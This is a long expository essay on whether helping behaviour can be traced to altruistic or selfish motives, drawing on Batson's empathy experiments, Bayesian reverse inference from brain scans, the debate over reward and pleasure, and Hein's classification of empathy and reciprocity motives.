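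If Hobbes wanted only relief, he could also have got it by crossing the street, which might have been easier than giving alms. Crossing the street would not have satisfied a desire for the beggar to eat. Batson's method relies on this difference. He takes one selfish explanation at a time and identifies what, apart from helping, would satisfy the selfish desire. He then makes that alternative easy for some participants and difficult for others. He also leads some to feel more empathy than others, because his hypothesis is that empathy produces an altruistic desire. If people help from the selfish desire, they should help less when the alternative is easy. If his hypothesis is right, those who feel more empathy should still help.

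Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues published the best-known test in 1981. Students watched a recording of Elaine, who was working with the experimenters, appearing to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she did a task. They thought she was another student and that the broadcast was live. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take her place.

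People tend to feel more empathy for those they think are like them. To vary empathy, the researchers therefore gave each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused.

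| Empathy | Escape | Helping predicted if people want relief from distress | Helping predicted if empathy produces altruism | Students who agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low | Difficult | High | High | 64% |
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Difficult | High | High | 82% |

The two hypotheses predict different behaviour only for students who felt high empathy and could easily leave. If those students wanted only relief, most should have left, but 91% offered to take the shocks. Many more low-empathy students helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, which suggests that leaving was a real way out for people concerned mainly with their own discomfort.

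Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. But the gap between 18% and 91% is much larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that varied escape in another way and used another person in need.

In one experiment the researchers broke the pattern by telling students that the shocks would be clearly painful, though not harmful. Even students who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave when they could. The researchers had expected this, since an altruistic desire can be weaker than the desire to avoid pain. This limits what the method can show, because Ana could walk away from someone in need and still have an ultimate desire to help.

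### Distress that lasts after leaving

The experiment with Elaine relies on the assumption that students expected to feel better once they left. That is plausible for students who felt little empathy, but those who felt a lot may have expected to go on thinking about her. Someone who left her own mother in grave distress would hardly expect to stop thinking about it. If the high-empathy students thought that only helping would stop their distress, the selfish hypothesis also predicts that they would help, however easy it was to leave.

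Stocks and colleagues tested this possibility in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could escape psychologically as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants believed psychological escape was fairly easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as strong support for Batson's reading of his experiments. The result makes escape from lasting distress a poor general explanation of why high-empathy participants help, though it doesn't rule out that some people, perhaps including Ana, help for that reason.

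### Other people's opinions, and God's

Another selfish explanation is that people help because others will think badly of them if they don't. This *social punishment hypothesis* can explain the effect of empathy only if people also expect more disapproval when the person in need arouses empathy. Fultz and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 1986 by varying whether anyone would know if a participant refused to help.

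Students read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from out of state who said she was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The researchers told some students to imagine how Janet felt, and others to stay objective and concentrate on her writing techniques. The students then had an unexpected chance to volunteer for a study of long-term relationships that would involve meeting Janet, and could say how much time they would spend with her over the next month.

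The researchers made refusal as private as they could for half of the students. These students believed that nobody else would read Janet's notes and that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them to meet her. They filled in anonymous questionnaires and returned their decisions in sealed envelopes. The other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would find out if they refused. High-empathy students offered more help than low-empathy students in both conditions. If fear of disapproval explained the effect of empathy, secrecy should have removed that difference.

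The researchers could keep the decision secret from Janet, the professor and other students, but many people believe that a supernatural being, such as God, observes what they do and may punish them for it. If they also think that God is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone who arouses their sympathy, they have a selfish reason to help even in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *divine punishment hypothesis* and notes that it predicts the same results as altruism in both the Janet and Elaine experiments.

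Batson and his colleagues have not tested this hypothesis, although the encyclopedia's notes mention that they have studied religion and helping. They found that among Christians, two common religious outlooks went with more helping, but apparently for selfish reasons, and a third was consistent with altruism. Researchers could respond to the objection by running the experiments on people who don't believe in any such being. If fear of God explains the earlier results, nonbelievers who feel empathy should stop helping when they can refuse in secret or leave easily. Researchers would have to identify the nonbelievers mainly by asking them, so this test of behaviour would also depend on testimony.

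### Whether helpers confuse themselves with others

Some psychologists think that empathy changes how people see themselves. If Ana feels such a bond with the stranger that she no longer distinguishes his welfare from her own, helping him may be a form of helping herself. Batson accepts that the contrast between altruism and egoism makes no sense unless the helper sees herself and the other person as distinct.

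Cialdini and colleagues (1997) tried to measure this *self-other merging* by asking participants about someone they might help. Participants saw seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and chose the pair that best represented their relationship with that person. They also rated how far they would use the word "we" to describe the relationship. In three studies, oneness measured this way appeared to explain helping, and empathy did not seem to have any causal effect of its own.

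Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that these studies had methodological problems. They ran two experiments designed to avoid these problems and found that empathy clearly contributed to helping.

Philosophers reply instead that the circles don't measure the right thing. Helping another person is a way of helping oneself only if the helper believes that the two of them are literally one person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia saves money at 30 for her own old age. She is looking after herself, even if she will be very different at 70. Choosing two overlapping circles shows only that someone feels close or similar to another person. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that anyone who really believed he existed in two separate bodies would most naturally count as delusional.

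This reply seems right about what merging would have to mean, but it doesn't settle whether empathy or a feeling of closeness causes the helping. Even if closeness is the cause, egoism doesn't follow, because people who feel close to a friend may want the friend to be well for the friend's own sake.

### Rules and habits

Batson's experiments mostly compare altruism with selfish motives, but people also help because they think they should. Batson calls the ultimate desire to uphold a moral principle *principlism*, and wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence for or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the problem is wider than he supposed, because people learn all sorts of rules from their culture and may have ultimate desires to follow many of them. A defender of altruism would have to exclude every such desire that could have produced the help.

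The data on Elaine count against the explanation that students helped only because they believed one should help anyone in pain. If that were so, the low-empathy students should have helped too, but only 18% did when they were free to leave. The belief that one should look after people like oneself fits better, because the high-empathy students were the ones who had read that Elaine shared their values. To distinguish this motive from concern for Elaine, researchers could compare people who learn that their help worked with people who learn that it failed through no fault of their own. People who wanted Elaine to be spared should want to try again if their help failed, while people who only wanted to do their duty have done it either way.

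Some helping may not come from an ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015) argue that one brain system repeats actions that brought rewards in the past, even when no reward is available, and that another produces responses that helped our ancestors to reproduce. Ana might give out of habit because her parents praised her for giving when she was a child. She would no longer be seeking praise, but she might not be acting from concern either.

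Studies of young children show how hard it is to rule out habit. Warneken and Tomasello found that children of about 18 months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. They do this without a reward, and even when their parents are absent. Children this young are probably not managing their reputations, which makes one selfish explanation less likely. But adults may have rewarded them for helping before, so the studies can't show that the children have an ultimate desire for the adult's well-being.

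### What a replication can and cannot confirm

Most experiments on empathy and helping used few participants, and many findings from small psychology experiments have failed to replicate. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) therefore ran a much larger online study, with 680 people, and registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found clear support for the link between empathy and helping.

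Egoists can accept Batson's link between empathy and helping, because people who feel empathy might help in order to relieve their own distress. Batson's evidence against egoism comes from whether these people still help when they can easily escape or secretly refuse. Replicating the link makes it more likely that the link is real, but doesn't confirm those further results or show whether altruism or egoism explains it.

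McAuliffe and colleagues also found a problem with a standard way of inducing empathy. Telling people to imagine how someone feels may raise their empathy little or not at all. According to the encyclopedia's notes, the groups seem to differ because the instruction to stay objective lowers empathy. Readers of Janet's notes in the high-empathy group may have felt only the sympathy they would have felt anyway. Comparing the groups can still be informative, but a researcher shouldn't assume that an instruction meant to create a motive has done so.

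### From a pattern to a person

Batson defends his conclusion with Sherlock Holmes's line that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. He calls the conclusion tentative and says a plausible new egoistic explanation could change it. But elimination leads to a single answer only if you start with every possible reason for helping, and nobody has a complete list. Habit, fear of God and obedience to a norm all remain possible.

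The experiments still show more than a single donation or interview could. The simplest selfish motives don't predict that empathy will lead people to help whether or not they can leave and whether or not anyone will know. Keeping a selfish explanation requires extra assumptions, some of which researchers can test by varying the situation again. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to tell motives apart if they observe it across situations in which the motives predict different acts. The more such situations they try, the fewer possible motives remain, though they may never get down to one.

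The pattern also describes groups rather than individuals. Each student who watched Elaine faced only one of the four situations, so nobody knows what a particular student would have done in the others. Ten of the 11 high-empathy students who could easily leave offered to help, but so did two of the 11 low-empathy students in the same position, so some of the ten might have helped anyway for another reason. A researcher who labelled all ten "altruistic" would probably mislabel some of them and could not tell which from the data. The same difficulty arises when researchers label brain scans by the motive they tried to induce, as Hein and colleagues did. To label Ana's motive with more confidence, a researcher would have to see how she behaves when she can give in secret, when somebody else will pay, and when she can easily stop thinking about the stranger. Even then, the researcher would have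 to assume that her motive stayed the same between tests.

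## Inferring a motive from an active brain region

When behavioural experiments leave several motives open, a researcher might hope to use a brain scan to decide between them. Suppose the scan shows that Ana's striatum becomes active as she gives her 50 pounds. The striatum is a group of structures deep in the brain that responds when people receive money and other rewards, so neuroscientists count it among the brain's *reward regions*. Concluding from this activity that Ana gave for the sake of a reward takes two inferences, and either can be wrong. The first is that she finds giving rewarding, and the second is that she gave for the sake of that reward.

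### How much an active region shows

Concluding from the activity that Ana found it rewarding to give is a reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of such inferences. Typically, researchers find a region active during a task, note that it was also active in earlier studies of a certain mental process, and conclude that the task involves that process. Two of Poldrack's examples concern the striatum. In one, people in an economic game punished players who had failed to cooperate, and the researchers inferred from activity in the striatum that punishing was rewarding. In the other, the striatum was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats receiving cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

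These inferences are not deductively valid. Reward may activate the striatum, but so may other things, just as a burst pipe can wet a street as well as rain can. The inference would be valid only if the region were active when, and only when, the process took place. Activity can still be evidence, however, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how strong it is. If M is the mental process and A is the activity:

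P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

P(M) is the *prior*, the probability before the researcher looks at the scan that the process is taking place. P(M | A) is the *posterior*, the probability after she sees the activity. P(A | M) is how often the region is active when the process takes place, and P(A | not M) is how often it is active when the process doesn't. The *Bayes factor* is P(A | M) divided by P(A | not M). Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

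Poldrack applied the formula to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Activity appeared in a 20 mm cube in Broca's area in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language (about 19%) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (about 8.5%). The Bayes factor is the ratio of these rates, about 2.3, so activity in the cube would raise a prior probability of 0.5 that a task involved language to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor from 1 to 3 is weak evidence, from 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. The evidence was therefore weak even for one of the best-known links between a brain region and a mental ability.

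The posterior also depends heavily on the prior. If the prior chance that the task involved language had been 10%, the same activity would have raised it only to about 20%. Poldrack points out that researchers generally use reverse inference for processes their task doesn't directly manipulate, where the prior is relatively low.

Smaller regions can be more informative. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 mm and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 mm. In one standard atlas, Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so a researcher who reports only that "Broca's area was active" loses some of the evidence. Researchers can also feed the pattern across many voxels to a classifier, though Weiskopf argues in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* that this doesn't by itself solve the problem of reverse inference.

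Reward may be an easier case than language. Applying Poldrack's method to the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the striatum, gives a Bayes factor of about 9 for reward. This figure is probably too high, because studies that find the expected activity are more likely to be published. It also covers papers that define "reward" in different ways. Still, a researcher who sees activity there has a fair reason to think that something rewarding is going on, though not yet that Ana gave in order to get the reward.

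### What the formula says about Ana

To get from reward to motive, the researcher has to compare how likely the activity is under different motives. Suppose that Ana gave either purely out of concern for the stranger or purely for the pleasure of giving, and that the researcher thinks each equally likely. Suppose also that reward regions are active in 70% of people who give out of concern and in 70% of people who give for pleasure. The probability that Ana gave for pleasure is then:

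0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.5

The scan has not changed the researcher's estimate of Ana's motive. The same would be true if both figures were 99%, because only their ratio matters. Scanning Ana ten more times would make the researcher surer that the region was active, but no surer what the activity meant.

If reward regions are instead active in 60% of people who give for pleasure and 40% of those who give out of concern, activity raises the probability that Ana gave for pleasure from 50% to 60%. Inactivity would lower it to 40%. A researcher who already had good evidence that Ana gave out of concern, and thought this 80% likely, would still think it about 73% likely after seeing the activity.

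The same arithmetic applies to behaviour, as Poldrack notes, because people also infer mental processes backwards from what someone does. In Batson's experiment with Elaine, among the students who could easily leave, 10 of the 11 in the high-empathy group and 2 of the 11 in the low-empathy group offered to take her shocks. If a student was equally likely to be in either group, an offer to help raises the probability that the student was in the high-empathy group from 50% to 83%, a Bayes factor of 5. The groups were small, and being in the high-empathy group is not the same as having an altruistic motive. But one choice in a well-designed situation can be better evidence than a scan that raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

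Poldrack recommends using behavioural evidence to raise the prior before relying on a scan. In his example, Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from brain activity that personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several other people, engage emotion more than impersonal ones. They also found that people took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate in personal dilemmas, while the opposite held in impersonal ones. They took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. The more plausible this interpretation is, the more it supports their inference from the scans.

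### Where the probabilities come from

The figures of 60% and 40% were invented. A researcher might look for real ones in a database, as Poldrack did with BrainMap. BrainMap classified experiments under broad headings such as language, memory, attention, music and reasoning. Poldrack considered this the main limitation of his analysis, since scientists usually want to infer something more specific than "language". A heading for altruistic motives would help only if the people who filed experiments under it knew the participants' motives.

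A later database, NeuroSynth, replaces hand-coding with an automatic search. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, it searches the text of more than 14,000 studies for terms that appear more than once per thousand words. For any point in the brain, it compares how often papers that use a term report activity there with how often other papers do. The term stands in for the mental process. This may work tolerably well for "pain", since people in pain experiments are usually in pain. It would work badly for "altruism", because a paper can use the word often even if none of its volunteers had an altruistic motive.

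Choosing the prior is also a problem. NeuroSynth sets it to 0.5 for every term, although 16% of its studies concern memory and only 3.5% concern pain. Using the actual shares would not obviously be better, because they reflect what scientists choose to study, which may not match how often people feel pain. For Ana, the prior should be the probability that someone like her, in her situation, gives out of concern, which can't be found by counting brain-imaging papers.

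Researchers can disagree even about a simple process with plenty of data, as a dispute over pain shows. In 2015 the neuroscientists Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region that many kinds of task activate, is selective for pain. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, NeuroSynth's creator, Tal Yarkoni, objected that they had mainly compared pain with just three other groups of terms. He also objected that they had ranked the terms by a statistic that measures the strength of the evidence for an association, which can be high even when the association is weak, instead of comparing the posterior probabilities.

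Databases devoted to altruism have a more basic problem, which is that they classify tasks rather than motives. In *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies that measured brain activity or bodily responses, such as heart rate, in connection with altruism. They defined altruistic motivation as an impetus to increase another's welfare, then classified 37 of the studies' tasks as "core altruistic" and the other eight as "borderline" or "strategic". Most of the core tasks involved giving up money. This is a sensible way to organise the literature, but a volunteer who donates because it feels good is still doing a core altruistic task. From those studies, the researcher could count how often reward regions are active when people make costly gifts, but she needs to know how often they are active for each motive behind such gifts.

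She could get those figures only from donors whose motives she already knew, which is premise 3 of the correlation argument. Even for a more familiar state, researchers usually start from what people say. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a study that finds a pattern of activity in people who report anxiety. Someone who later infers from that pattern that a person is anxious is relying on those reports and on the assumption that no other state produces the pattern.

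### Comparing one motive with one rival

The philosopher Edouard Machery defends reverse inference by asking less of it. Poldrack compares activity when a process is taking place with activity when it isn't, and "isn't" covers everything else a brain can do. Since most regions take part in many processes, the resulting evidence is often weak. On Machery's view, the activity need only be more likely on one hypothesis than on a named rival. For Ana, the researcher would compare only these two numbers:

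P(activity | she gave for pleasure) and P(activity | she gave out of concern)

It no longer matters that the striatum is also active when people gamble or listen to music, because nobody is proposing that Ana was doing either. As Calzavarini and Cevolani note, the researcher also doesn't have to set a prior, which would mean making a difficult judgement about how likely each motive was to begin with. If the probability of the activity is 0.6 given pleasure and 0.4 given concern, the activity favours pleasure over concern by 3 to 2.

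She still needs the two numbers, however, and can get them only from known cases or from a theory that people have tested on known cases. She also learns less than she may think. Suppose Ana might instead have given because she promised her sister that she would, and that reward regions are active in 80% of people who keep a promise, perhaps because they are relieved to have done it. If the three motives start out equally likely, their probabilities after the scan are:

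| Motive | Before the scan | Chance of activity | After the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 33% | 0.6 | 33% |
| Concern | 33% | 0.4 | 22% |
| Promise | 33% | 0.8 | 44% |

By Machery's method, the activity favours pleasure over concern, but the probability that Ana gave for pleasure is no higher than before. A related danger is choosing what philosophers call "the best of a bad lot". The comparison also assumes that Ana had only one motive. To allow for two at once, the researcher would have to add the combination as another hypothesis and find out how often reward regions are active in people who have both motives.

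*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) describes a different comparison, which doesn't require knowing what any particular region does. Researchers find two conditions that involve different mental processes according to one theory but not another. If the two conditions produce activity that differs in kind and not just in amount, the result favours the first theory.

Henson's own example comes from a disagreement about memory. Some psychologists think recognising a word depends only on how strong the memory is, while others think recollecting details and finding something familiar are separate processes. Henson and colleagues compared words that volunteers said they "remembered" with words they said they just "knew". The posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain, was more active for remembered words, and a region in the right frontal lobe was more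 active for known ones. Both regions were more active than they were for new words, so one was not just shutting down as the other became active. A difference in memory strength alone would not easily explain this pattern.

An egoist, who holds that all giving aims at pleasure, can accept that secret and public gifts produce clearly different kinds of brain activity. Both donors may ultimately want pleasure but pursue it by different means, one of which involves thinking about an audience. The difference would refute egoism only if egoism predicted the same kind of activity in both cases. Henson stresses that his method always depends on the theories being compared. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues found that the right frontal region was most active when people were unsure of their answer, whether or not they had seen the word before. The region seemed to be involved in checking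 an answer, which a believer in a single memory process could accept. Henson's original experiment also relied on testimony, because it sorted its trials by what the volunteers said about their memories.

### Reward regions in studies of giving

In 2006, Jorge Moll and colleagues scanned people while they decided whether to donate to real charities or oppose them. In 2007, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart scanned people during transfers of money that affected both their own account and a charity's. Half the transfers were compulsory and half voluntary, according to Orui and colleagues. Both teams found reward-related activity when people gave money to charity or saw charity receive it. Some readers take such results to show that generosity is selfish, because the brain treats giving as a reward.

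Compulsory transfers, like the ones the Oregon volunteers couldn't influence, can show that a volunteer likes the charity having the money, but not whether she would give to get that pleasure. If her reward regions respond more when she chooses the transfer herself, some of the extra response may come from pride in the choice, but it may also come from the act of choosing.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jo Cutler and Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn pooled the results of fMRI studies of altruistic and strategic giving. People give strategically when they expect something back, such as a favour or a better reputation. Comparing the two could show whether the brain responds differently when a gift may bring a return. But the opportunity for a return is a feature of the situation, not the giver's motive. People may give out of concern even when they could expect repayment, or for the glow when they could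 not. If reward regions are active in both kinds of giving, their activity does little to distinguish the two. If they are more active in strategic giving, that might be because people are looking forward to the repayment, and it wouldn't follow that people who expect no repayment are free of selfish motives.

So "reward activity, therefore selfish" fails as a general rule. At least three states of mind could produce the activity in Ana's scan:

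- She gave in order to feel pleasure, and the activity reflects the pleasure she was after.
- She gave because she wanted the stranger to recover, and the activity reflects her pleasure at getting what she wanted.
- She gave because she wanted the stranger to recover, and the activity registers how much she valued the recovery, whether or not she felt any pleasure.

Only someone in the first state is giving selfishly, and the scan alone doesn't show that Ana is in it.

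### Pleasure as a by-product

Butler's example of pleasure as a by-product was eating. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he observes that people would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone if they didn't already have an appetite for food. The encyclopedia adds the example of a runner who comes second. She will be happy if she wanted to finish in the top three, but disappointed if she cared only about winning. A scanner might well show a reward response in the first case and none in the second, even though the result was the same, because what she wanted beforehand was different.

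If people's reward regions respond when a charity gains money, the natural explanation is that they wanted the charity to have it, since someone indifferent to the charity would have no obvious reason to be pleased. The activity is therefore some evidence that the donor cares about the outcome, as an altruist would, and some evidence against the selfish reading of the charity experiments. It is not proof, because people sometimes feel pleasure without any earlier desire, as when someone enjoys the smell of a bakery she didn't know was there. The donor's desire may also be instrumental, meaning that she wants the charity to have the money only as a means to something else.

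An older argument for egoism makes a similar mistake. It holds that everyone acts to satisfy their own desires and therefore acts for their own satisfaction. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished wanting a desire to be satisfied from wanting one's own satisfaction. A desire is satisfied when the thing one wanted happens. If a man wants his grandchildren to go to university and they go after he dies, his desire is satisfied, but he feels nothing. If activity in the striatum showed that Ana had got what she wanted, it would show that her desire was satisfied, which is consistent with any theory of motivation.

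Timing does not settle the question either. A reward response before the gift may be a by-product, just as pleasure afterwards may be, because people also enjoy looking forward to things that they want for other reasons. Parents may look forward to a child's birthday and still be planning it for the child. Timing is even harder to use with fMRI because the signal is slow. Ana may imagine the recovery, decide to give and feel pleased with herself before it has finished rising.

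Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In a *functional* one, a scientist concludes that a process is taking place because the region's function is to carry it out. In a *predictive* one, she relies only on the activity and the process tending to occur together, so the activity might be a mere side effect of whatever carries out the process. One of his examples of prediction is a study in which activity in the nucleus accumbens predicted which crowdfunding projects would succeed. Such a prediction could be valuable to someone raising money, but it wouldn't show whether the backers wanted the projects to exist or wanted to feel like patrons. Similarly, activity in Ana's striatum might predict how much she will give next month and yet be only an effect of her wanting the stranger to recover.

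### Value without pleasure

Anyone who chooses between options needs some way to compare them. If Ana wants the stranger to recover and also wants to keep her 50 pounds, something in her brain has to register that one matters more to her than the other. This would be true whether she were a perfect altruist or gave from a cold sense of duty. Since every kind of donor has to weigh the gift against its cost, activity in regions that register value is likely whatever the motive, and the Bayes factor between altruism and egoism will be close to 1.

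The name "reward region" hides this possibility, because in everyday English a reward is something pleasant that one gets for oneself. In neuroscience the word often covers anything that an animal or person will work for. The nucleus accumbens commonly responds to losses as well as gains, and its activity often follows *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome and what the person expected:

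prediction error = value of the outcome − value expected

If Ana expects the fund to receive her 50 pounds and then learns that a sponsor has doubled it, the prediction error is positive. If she learns that the bank took 10 pounds in fees, the error is negative. In both cases the signal depends on how much she values money going to the fund. She might have this signal while feeling very little, just as someone checking familiar accounts can notice an unexpected surplus without much joy.

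A researcher could try to separate value from pleasure by asking Ana how pleased she was and checking whether the activity followed her ratings. If it followed the size of the gift more closely, that would be some evidence that it registers value rather than pleasure. But the ratings are self-reports, and a poor match might mean only that Ana reports her pleasure inaccurately. The researcher would need some other sign of pleasure, and the same problem arises in the debate over whether the brain's reward system supports hedonism.

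### Wanting something without liking it

*Psychological hedonism* is the version of egoism that says people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended it in 1990 with evidence from neuroscience. Rats will repeatedly press a lever to send a small electric current to certain places in their brains, which led researchers to speak of a reward centre. Morillo argued that this centre drives motivation and that the activity in it is pleasure. If food, company and the recovery of strangers all attract people by causing the same internal event, perhaps that event is what people ultimately want. She acknowledged that the argument was speculative.

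Her argument works only if the reward event is a pleasure and that pleasure is what people want. Even if the event is pleasant and occurs in every motivated act, it doesn't follow that people want the pleasure. Every act of giving also requires activity in the neurons that move the donor's hand, but nobody gives in order to have active motor neurons. A state can help cause a desire without being what the desire is for. Hedonists therefore need evidence that people's desires change when they expect the pleasure to disappear.

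Timothy Schroeder, another philosopher, attacked the claim that the reward event is a pleasure. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he drew on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's finding that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and Berridge used these reactions as a sign of liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger central to the reward system, will not seek food and can starve with food in front of them. But when an experimenter puts something sweet in their mouths, they lick their lips as much as other rats do. Rats with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more liking for it.

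If wanting and liking can separate in this way, activity in the dopamine system is poor evidence of pleasure. Schroeder thinks reward and pleasure are distinct, although one often leads to the other, which would explain why they are so easy to confuse. When Ana gives and enjoys it, both systems may be active, and fMRI may be unable to show which one motivated her.

Schroeder's reply undermines Morillo's argument but does not refute hedonism. A hedonist can say that people, unlike dopamine-depleted rats, plan according to what they expect to enjoy, and that this expectation motivates them. The reply also does not support altruism in particular, since an addict may crave a drug he no longer enjoys, and that craving is not concern for others. The separation of wanting from enjoyment shows at most that some desires are for things other than pleasure, and it leaves open whether those things include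 the welfare of strangers. Some hedonists may also reply that Ana came to want other people's recovery because helping once brought her pleasure, but how she acquired the desire does not settle what it is now for.

Both sides rely on behaviour to interpret the brain activity. Morillo's side needed the rats' lever-pressing to identify a reward centre, and then needed a reason to treat the pressing as a sign of pleasure. A rat might press a lever because the current makes it want to press again, without enjoying it. Schroeder's side needed a sign of liking that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works, because otherwise they could not have separated wanting from liking in the data. The facial reactions provided one, but only if they express pleasure and are not mere reflexes. Similar reactions in human babies make that plausible, and so does the fact that hungry rats react more favourably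 to a sweet taste than full rats do, as they probably would if they enjoyed it.

To apply the debate to Ana, researchers would need comparable evidence about giving. They might tell donors that a pill will numb all their feelings about the gift, both the glow of giving and any guilt at refusing, for as long as they remember it. If hedonism is true, donors who believe this and have nothing else to gain should see no reason to give. If many of them still gave as much as before, pleasure would be a poor explanation of their giving, even if their reward regions were active. The researchers would have to check that the donors really believed in the pill, by asking them or by watching other choices where only their feelings were at stake.

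## Experiments that classify motives from patterns of brain activity

A researcher who wants to know how a motive shows up in the brain needs people whose motives she already knows. Hein and colleagues tried to induce known motives in the laboratory by giving some volunteers a reason to feel empathy for a stranger and others a reason to return a stranger's favour. They then tested whether they could tell from brain scans which reason lay behind a volunteer's gifts. They wanted to know whether a researcher could do this even without knowing anything about the person's behaviour, or when the behaviour fitted several motives, as Ana's does.

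### Two reasons for the same gift

Hein and colleagues randomly assigned 18 volunteers to an empathy group and 16 to a reciprocity group. Each volunteer sat between two partners who were secretly working with the experimenters. In the empathy group, the volunteer repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner gave up money in several rounds to save the volunteer from shocks. The other partner in each group did nothing to invite empathy or gratitude and served as a baseline.

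All the volunteers then did the same task in the scanner. In each round they could take more money for themselves or give some up so that their partner got more. Both groups gave more often to the partner who had suffered or done them a favour than to the baseline partner. The increase was about the same in each group, and the researchers put the probability that the two inductions had equal effects at 84%.

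Volunteers in both groups received the same number of painful shocks, so a classifier could not succeed merely by detecting who had been hurt. The researchers also compared each volunteer's gifts to one partner with her gifts to the baseline partner. This should remove many differences between people that are unrelated to the motive, such as nervousness in the scanner.

To check that the inductions had worked, the researchers asked the volunteers how they felt. In the empathy group, volunteers who felt worse when they saw their partner in pain gave to that partner more often later (a correlation of −0.51 between how good they felt and how often they gave). In the reciprocity group, those who felt better after their partner's decision gave more often (a correlation of 0.57).

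### From three brain regions to a prediction

The researchers searched the whole brain for regions whose activity differed between gifts motivated by empathy and gifts motivated by reciprocity. They found none, even by a very lenient standard. They then compared both kinds of gift with gifts to the baseline partners and found differences in three regions: the anterior cingulate cortex and the left anterior insula, both of which respond when people see others in pain, and the left ventral striatum, one of the reward regions.

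Since activity in these regions did not distinguish the groups, the researchers used dynamic causal modelling to estimate how the regions influenced one another. Their model had an input into each region from outside the network, and four connections:

- anterior cingulate cortex → anterior insula
- anterior insula → anterior cingulate cortex
- anterior insula → ventral striatum
- anterior cingulate cortex → ventral striatum

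For each of these seven components, they calculated:

change = strength when giving to the empathy or reciprocity partner − strength when giving to the baseline partner

This gave them seven numbers per volunteer. They fed the numbers to a support vector machine, a type of classifier that places the boundary between two categories as far as possible from the nearest examples. To predict a volunteer's group, they used a classifier fitted only to other people's scans. They also tried classifiers that used regional activity or the volunteers' choices:

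| What the classifier used | Accuracy | Approximate number correct out of 34 | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in all seven model components | 68.4% | 23 | 0.016 |
| Change in the best three components | 77% | 26 | 0.0007 |
| Activity in the three regions | 55.2% | 19 | 0.3 |
| Change in altruistic choices | 41% | 14 | 0.93 |
| Baseline altruistic choices and change | 64.2% | 22 | 0.051 |
| Baseline strength of components and change | 83% | 28 | 0.00004 |

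Chance is 50%, and a low P-value means that guessing would rarely do so well. The numbers correct are approximate because the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight although one was slightly larger. The last two rows come from a note at the end of the paper, where the researchers used each volunteer's behaviour or connectivity with the baseline partner as well as how it changed.

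The three best components were the two connections between the insula and the cingulate cortex and the one from the insula to the striatum. The insula–striatum connection, which had the largest weight, was strongly positive when people repaid a favour and slightly negative when they gave from empathy. When they gave to the baseline partner, the network was similar to the network for empathy.

Because of that similarity, the classifier could mislabel Ana's motive. The two groups differ mainly in something that happens in reciprocity, so "empathy" may only mean "no sign of reciprocity". The stranger has never done Ana a favour, so the classifier might label her gift "empathy" even if she gave out of admiration. It has no category for admiration and was not trained on people who gave for that reason.

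### How much 34 people can show

In the University of Zurich's 2016 announcement of the study, Hein said that the two motives affected the interplay between brain regions so differently that it could reveal a person's motive "with high accuracy". An accuracy of 68.4% on 34 people is a less certain result than that suggests. A rough standard error is:

√(0.684 × 0.316 / 34) ≈ 0.08

The true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 84%. This range is approximate because the calculation treats the 34 predictions as independent, although the classifiers that made them shared most of their training data. To estimate the accuracy to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 330 people.

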